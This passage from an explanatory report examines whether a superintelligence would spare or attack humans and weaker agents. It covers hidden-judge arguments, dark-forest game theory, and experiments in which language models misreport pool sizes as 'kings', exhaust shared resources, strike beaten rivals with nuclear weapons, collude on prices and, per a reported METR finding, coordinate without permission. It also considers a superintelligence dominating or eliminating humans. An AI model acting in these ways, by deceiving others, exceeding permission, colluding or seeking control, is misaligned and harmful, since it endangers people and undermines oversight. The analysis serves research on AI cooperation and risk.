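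A follow-up, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), tested whether language models could be persuaded to defer to the host. In 30 fictional scenarios, each model chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18% of the time, and 35% after reading principles based on a 90% chance that the host exists. Gemini 3 Pro's successor shifted less, and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly shifted. Most results came from only three runs, and it is unclear how much the models were reasoning about the host rather than reacting to the wording.

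The models' criticisms of the idea were better than their defences of it. One model's objection was that deferring to simulators and deferring to aliens would need entirely different justifications. Another model's was a "False God Exploit", in which others take advantage of an AI's deference to its host, for instance by faking a message from the host to control the AI.

### When restraint pays

The prudential argument can be reduced to a simple condition. Let *p* be the probability that someone able to reward or punish the agent will judge its conduct. Let *D* be the difference that good conduct makes to how the judge treats it, and *G* what the agent gives up by holding back. Restraint pays if

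*p* × *D* > *G*.

As an illustration, suppose a superintelligence could gain 1 unit of value by seizing what humans have, and a judge would treat it 50 units better for leaving them alone. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 2% chance that such a judge exists. The table shows how this threshold changes with those two values.

| Gain forgone (*G*) | Difference in treatment (*D*) | Probability of a judge above which restraint pays |
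|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.002% |
| 20 | 50 | 40% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The fourth row might apply if sparing humans meant giving up only the tiny share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. The last might apply if the surviving humans could build a rival AI, because the superintelligence would then risk losing far more than sunlight.

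A judge might instead reward conquest. For example, a simulator might be looking for a ruthless AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a judge who rewards restraint and a 4% chance of one who rewards conquest. If *D* is 50 for both, restraint has an expected benefit of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gives up. If the two judges were equally likely, restraint would have no expected benefit, however large *D* was. This weakens appeals to tiny probabilities of enormous rewards, because an agent may have no way to tell which kind of judge is more likely.

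A superintelligence might also become less uncertain as it learned more. Bostrom acknowledges that some prudential reasons may depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed successor would not share. This is a problem for attempts to persuade future AIs to spare humanity, such as *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a letter asking them to be "nice" to life from Earth. An argument from hidden judges works only if an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity still can't rule them out.

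### The dark forest

Fear of hidden rivals can also be a reason to attack them. In the "dark forest" argument, from the second novel in Liu Cixin's "Three-Body" trilogy, every civilisation's first need is to survive, and civilisations keep growing while the total amount of matter and energy stays the same. They cannot be sure of one another's intentions, and a weak civilisation may quickly become a strong one. Each therefore stays silent and destroys any other it finds. Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism* presents the argument as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no evidence of intelligent aliens if they probably exist.

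A superintelligence that accepted this argument might attack a distant civilisation for the same reasons that can lead a declining power to attack a known rival. Even if it only wanted to hide, that could be bad for humans, because it would have a reason to stop them from sending signals into space. This might mean controlling much of what they built.

Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) shows that the novel's two axioms produce this result only with further assumptions. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, Noah Smith asks who would do the exterminating if everyone were hiding.

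*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) describes a game in which many civilisations would benefit if someone destroyed a newly discovered planet, but each would prefer another to do it. If an attacker loses *c* by launching an attack and every civilisation gains *v* from the planet's destruction, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v* as the number of civilisations grows. With a thousand civilisations and *c* a tenth of *v*, each attacks with a probability of only about 0.2%, but there is a 90% chance that at least one does. The game assumes that attacks are anonymous, so attackers need not fear retaliation.

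*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Borisenko, 2026) argues that cooperative civilisations would prevail instead. A civilisation that settles other stars soon loses control of its colonies, which could then destroy it, so it has to learn to live with equals. Civilisations that defend one another also outlast those that don't, and they would not need standing forces because they could build weapons once an aggressor had revealed itself. Civilisations that attacked on sight or expanded carelessly would be rare.

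Collective defence has the same weakness as earlier coalitions, which is that each member would rather leave the fighting to others. Building weapons on demand also works only if the neighbours can still build them after the first attack. Borisenko even concludes that a benevolent civilisation almost certainly exists within 100 light years, and says no signal has been found because astronomers have searched for the wrong kind.

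### What separates caution from attack

The two conclusions depend partly on how easily civilisations can detect one another. Smith complains that Liu ignores very powerful telescopes. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, adds that any capable agent takes up space and gives off heat, so others could in principle find it. A superintelligence that used the resources of whole planets would probably be hard to hide. If detection is easy, hiding is less useful and distant observers are more likely to judge a civilisation, but attackers can also find targets more easily.

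Travel time makes attacks riskier. An attacker sees a target 100 light years away as it was a century ago, and an attack takes at least another century to arrive. The civilisation it hits is at least 200 years older than the one the attacker saw. Glass notes that a single century can separate a species that can cross interstellar space from one that cannot, so the target could have become stronger than the attacker. But distance also delays retaliation and makes it harder to settle a dispute by talking.

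Whether a superintelligence would attack also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies the target, hits it and destroys it, and no other civilisation responds. Even if each of these is 95% likely, the attacker has an 18.5% chance of punishment (1 − 0.95⁴). A target with colonies or copies of itself around many stars would be harder to destroy, which would raise that chance.

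Finally, a strike may reveal the attacker. Ou proves that attacking becomes less attractive as the number of third parties that might see it grows. If ten hidden civilisations each had an independent 5% chance of seeing a strike and punishing it, the chance that at least one would punish the attacker would be about 40%.

Dam examines how much unseen agents matter. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments of first strikes that Dam reviewed assume that all the players are known. In Dam's own model, an agent has found a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, but can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby.

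In one example, the neighbour is sure to attack in every later step, and each attack has a 99% chance of destroying the agent. A strike by the agent has a 90% chance of destroying the neighbour. The agent also has a 10% chance per step of perishing for other reasons. With nobody else there, the agent is present at the start of 2.63 of the first three steps on average if it strikes, and 1.91 if it does nothing.

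Striking could turn out worse even in this seemingly clear case, because an unseen agent might destroy the neighbour anyway, then protect the agent if it had done nothing and attack it if it had struck. Striking is sure to be better on average only if the agent thinks there is at most a 44.5% chance that an unseen agent will intervene. The limit falls to 39.8% with six later steps instead of two, and to 3.9% with two hundred. It would rise if the agent could assume that unseen agents were too far away to respond quickly.

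| Steps before an unseen agent could respond | Highest chance of intervention at which striking is sure to be better (six later steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 2 | 45.3% |
| 3 | 52.5% |
| 4 | 62.3% |
| 5 | 76.8% |

Above these limits, whether striking is right depends on what the agent believes unseen agents would do. The same is true of peaceful choices. If unseen agents might be close enough to respond immediately, and might help as well as attack, the limit is below 50% for every choice, including collaboration. If the agent could assume that they would never help it, the limit for collaboration could approach 100%, while the limit for striking would stay below 50%.

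Being noticed might even help an attacker. In another of Dam's examples, the agent's strike reveals it to a weak enemy, which attacks first. A stronger enemy is then slightly less likely to find the agent still there, just enough that it prefers another target. The agent is present for an average of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing.

### Whom the norms would protect

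Even if powerful agents shared norms, these might not cover humans. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh competing interests, such as giving one vote to each person, civilisation or unit of energy, or giving more votes to the more powerful. If votes depended on energy or power, humanity would count for almost nothing beside a galactic civilisation. In one of his examples, the existing superintelligences all want high rewards for themselves. They would prefer a newcomer that wanted them to have high rewards, and might see resources left to humans as wasted.

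Humans would be safer if some powerful members of the host cared about weak agents. Humans might also benefit if members used a superintelligence's treatment of humans to predict how it would later treat the members themselves.

A superintelligence might also favour a norm of protecting the weak because it does not know whether it is stronger than agents it has not yet met. Suppose that under this norm it loses 1 unit of value whenever it is the stronger agent and avoids losing 10 whenever it is the weaker. It gains from the norm if it expects to be the weaker agent in more than one in eleven encounters.

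But a superintelligence would gain more from a norm that protected only superintelligences than from one that also protected humans, much as AIs might agree on a property law that excluded humans. A stronger agent could then exclude the superintelligence in the same way. If it accepts that the strong may ignore anyone far enough below them, it has no protection against an agent as far above it as it is above humans. How much this should worry it depends on how likely it is to meet such an agent, which nobody knows.

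## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Most of the arguments so far concern idealised players, but researchers have also tested real AI systems in similar games against weaker, equal and stronger opponents. These experiments can show whether present systems respond to patience, power and threats as the theory predicts, and how much their behaviour depends on their instructions. They can't show what a superintelligence would do with something real at stake. The systems play for points, and their instructions often make it obvious that it is a game. Language models have also learned from text that includes much of the theory, so they may partly be repeating it.

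### How ability and patience affected simple agents

An early experiment, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), trained pairs of agents by trial and error in two video games. In Gathering, the agents collect apples, which grow back. Each can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the other from the game for a time. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the attacker alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, the agents are wolves chasing prey, and they earn more if both are nearby when one catches it.

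A neural network controlled each agent. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because larger networks can learn harder skills. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Greater ability therefore favoured the more difficult behaviour, whether it was aggressive or cooperative.

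More patient agents defected more often in both games. In Gathering, this was probably because an attack brings its reward only later, as in the models of elimination. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack. This somewhat supports Tipler's view that abundance prevents conflict, but only where a single agent can't use everything. A superintelligence could probably use far more than an agent that picks one apple at a time.

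### Language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used in earlier sections (5, 3, 1 and 0). In most tournaments, the opponents included ten standard strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger. The researchers told the models how likely the game was to end after each round and instructed them to maximise their total score. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the more successful strategies could gain copies at the expense of the others.

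With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if there is at most a 50% chance that the game ends after each round. A self-interested player therefore has reason to cooperate with an opponent playing grim trigger when that chance is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of the game ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
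|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Google's Gemini played roughly as it should according to the theory. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation was least likely to benefit it. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had no players left by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players.

Gemini's cooperation thus lasted only while it was useful. It also depended on the other players. In a tournament where most of the players were language models and each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini cooperated 92.5% of the time. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the models were small and are now old. GPT-4o mini's behaviour could reflect a preference for cooperation or a failure to work out the incentives.

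### Giving one agent more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) is the most direct test of unequal power. It resembles the GovSim fishing experiments described earlier, except that the agents can't talk to one another. Four copies of the same language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles before the next round, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses permanently.

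In each round, an agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. If it takes a dollar instead of leaving it, it gains about 8 cents and each of the other three loses 25 cents. The four agents can each take $15 from a full pool, $60 in total, without shrinking it.

Borah compared four conditions:

- **Equals:** all four agents choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
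- **Boss:** one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit.
- **King:** the last agent has no limit and can take everything that remains.
- **King who can misreport:** the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and only the king knows the true figure.

Borah ran each condition five times with each of eleven models, released between 2024 and early 2026. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

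| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
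| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 95 | 65 | 27 | 13 |

The pools' survival rate was on average 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport. Newer models did not always do better. Pools always survived when GPT-4o was king but never when its successor, GPT-5, was.

The kings that caused a collapse also hurt themselves. Suppose the other three agents take $12 each from a full pool, leaving $84. A king that takes all of it gets a payoff of 28, and the game ends. If it takes $24, it gets 8 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, or 23 in total, and the pool recovers. It could earn 281 by doing this for 11 rounds and taking everything in the twelfth and final round. A purely selfish king should therefore behave like the patient ruler in Thompson's model, who taxes people because they will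 produce more later.

GPT-4o came close to this. In typical runs its king limited itself to about $15 in round 11, then took about $75 in round 12. Its stated reason was that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month.

Most of the other kings took too much too early. GPT-4o mini's king took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool lasted one round. Lack of understanding doesn't fully explain this. When Borah asked six of the models separately whether to take the maximum immediately or follow a sustainable plan that paid more over several rounds, they chose correctly at least 92% of the time. Their behaviour as kings is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably be better at following a plan it recognised as better.

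With the same six models, the pool lasted longer when the leader's power was limited. It lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king, who had more power.

The effect of misreporting is less certain. The kings of these six models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low, which encouraged the others to take less. However, they had been told that the announcement did not have to be true. The power to misreport significantly increased the king's share of what remained, but it did not make the pool run out significantly sooner.

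The weaker agents also had no way to punish or remove the king. They could only take more themselves, which hastened the collapse. The experiment shows how models use power over agents that can barely resist, and cooperation is harder to achieve in that case than with a rival that can fight back.

### A rival that cannot retaliate

A leader that ruins a shared pool loses its own future income. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed this disadvantage by letting a model eliminate its rival without losing anything. The model advises Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. In the tenth and final round, the model chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear strike that destroys Beta and wins the game immediately.

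Touchent varied how much of the resource each side held before this choice. Alpha was losing with 10% to Beta's 55%, tied at 30% each, or winning with 55% to Beta's 10%. When Alpha was winning, it would win the game without a strike. The table shows how often each model launched a strike, out of about 30 runs in each case.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning | Winning, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
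| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the prompt was in English, four of the nine models always destroyed a rival they had already beaten. Claude Sonnet sometimes did so too, on the grounds that a strike would remove all remaining uncertainty. Claude Opus struck only when Alpha would otherwise lose.

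The instructions favoured a strike. They told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and they did not mention civilians or morality. Under the game's rules, a strike was always the safest way to win. The results show that many models had no strong tendency of their own to avoid a strike in this setting, but not that they would seek out such a situation.

### Crises between armed states

Deterrence requires a rival that can strike back. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 in total. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out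 nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

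After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2's results show why being able to retaliate is not enough to deter opponents. In games with no deadline, it had more nuclear strength than its opponents but lost all four games against other models. It had shown so much restraint that its opponents expected no serious response.

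A deadline changed this completely.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

When GPT-5.2 faced certain defeat at a known time, it escalated sharply, and its reputation for restraint made the attack a surprise. In one game, Claude was close to victory in the eleventh of twelve turns and took its opponent's caution for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear attack and won. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may be dangerous with it. But the deadline games also used different stories from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

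Copies of the same model did not reliably keep the peace. Claude used nuclear weapons against a copy of itself by the fourth turn, and the game ended in the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. In both cases the copies had the same character but different goals, because they led opposing countries.

In every game between a rising and a declining power, the models also argued for acting before the opportunity disappeared, much as Fearon's theory of shifting power predicts. But the scenario included a warning to the rising side that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may simply have been responding to that warning.

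### How much the wording matters

Small changes to the instructions can matter more than the balance of power. Sonnet struck a beaten rival 40% of the time with the English prompt, but never when Touchent translated it into Japanese. In another test, the English prompt included an instruction to reason only in a specified language. Sonnet launched a strike 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral objections or human lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. Models that nearly always launched a strike in English also did so in Japanese.

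Several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. The game results may therefore exaggerate how willing models would be to attack if they thought the situation was real. None of these experiments compared models that believed the situation was real with models that knew it was a test.

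GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which launched strikes in most of Touchent's English runs, were much less aggressive in another large experiment. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues always gave the nuclear role to a real country. They did not order the model to win, nor did they guarantee that the other side could not retaliate.

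The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about a crisis five times, with the options in a different order each time, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the text added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a possible nuclear strike.

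Some results hold when the wording changes. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, GPT-4o still preserved the pool and GPT-4o mini still destroyed it. But a single experiment can't establish that a model is generally aggressive or restrained. These experiments also did not include models released in the second half of 2026, which are considerably more capable.

### Whether training in isolation prevents cooperation

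*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that present training methods are unlikely to produce a cooperative superintelligence, however capable it becomes. It calls these methods solipsistic because developers train a model on fixed data and judge it by fixed tests, as if nobody would react to it. After release, people, institutions and other AIs change their behaviour in response to the model.

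In one example, competing AI booking services make false restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, although each system is doing what its designers asked. The more strongly a system exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason those others have to change that behaviour. Suppose a new version of a booking service would gain 10 if nobody reacted, but others' reactions reduce that gain by 12. Tests on past data would show an improvement of 10, but the service would end up 2 worse off.

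Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments with AI-run businesses as evidence. Language models that set prices in markets with few sellers settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In other simulated markets, models divided the products among themselves instead of competing. The businesses cooperated with one another at their customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues count this as a failure of cooperation, because they use the word to mean the process through which a whole society arrives at good arrangements.

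Training in isolation doesn't prevent AIs from working together. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that many AI agents in an evaluation had coordinated without permission. A superintelligence trained in isolation might deal reliably with other AIs and still treat humans badly.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict how others would react and plan accordingly, because no past data describe a world that contains such an AI and because people would also react to its predictions. They add that even an AI with perfect foresight would deny people any say in the solution if it imposed one, and that people might then resist.

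These replies are stronger against present systems than against a superintelligence, which could keep learning after its release and test its plans on a small scale first. The replies also assume that others remain free to respond. If a superintelligence could control or eliminate everyone whose reactions caused it trouble, it would not need to predict them. The difficulty that Trivedi and colleagues describe might then give it a reason to dominate.

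Trivedi and colleagues accept that their argument can be tested. If greater capability were enough to produce cooperation, failures to cooperate should become rarer as models improve. They believe these failures are becoming more common, because more capable systems exploit others more aggressively.

The evidence on whether more advanced models cooperate more is mixed. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the more advanced Gemini model cooperated in 85% of rounds when the chance of the game ending was 10%, compared with 63% for the basic version. With a 25% chance, the figures were 77% and 47%. OpenAI's advanced model also cooperated more than its basic one in both cases. But GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o when one agent was king. Borah also cites *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, in which models trained to reason at length contributed less to a shared fund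 and were less willing to pay to punish others.

A better test would compare models trained in the same way but differing in ability, and pair them with partners that learn from experience and differ in power. If the more capable models consistently produced better outcomes for everyone, including partners too weak to punish them, that would count heavily against the argument. Cooperation only with partners that could hurt them would be weaker evidence, because a self-interested agent would do the same.
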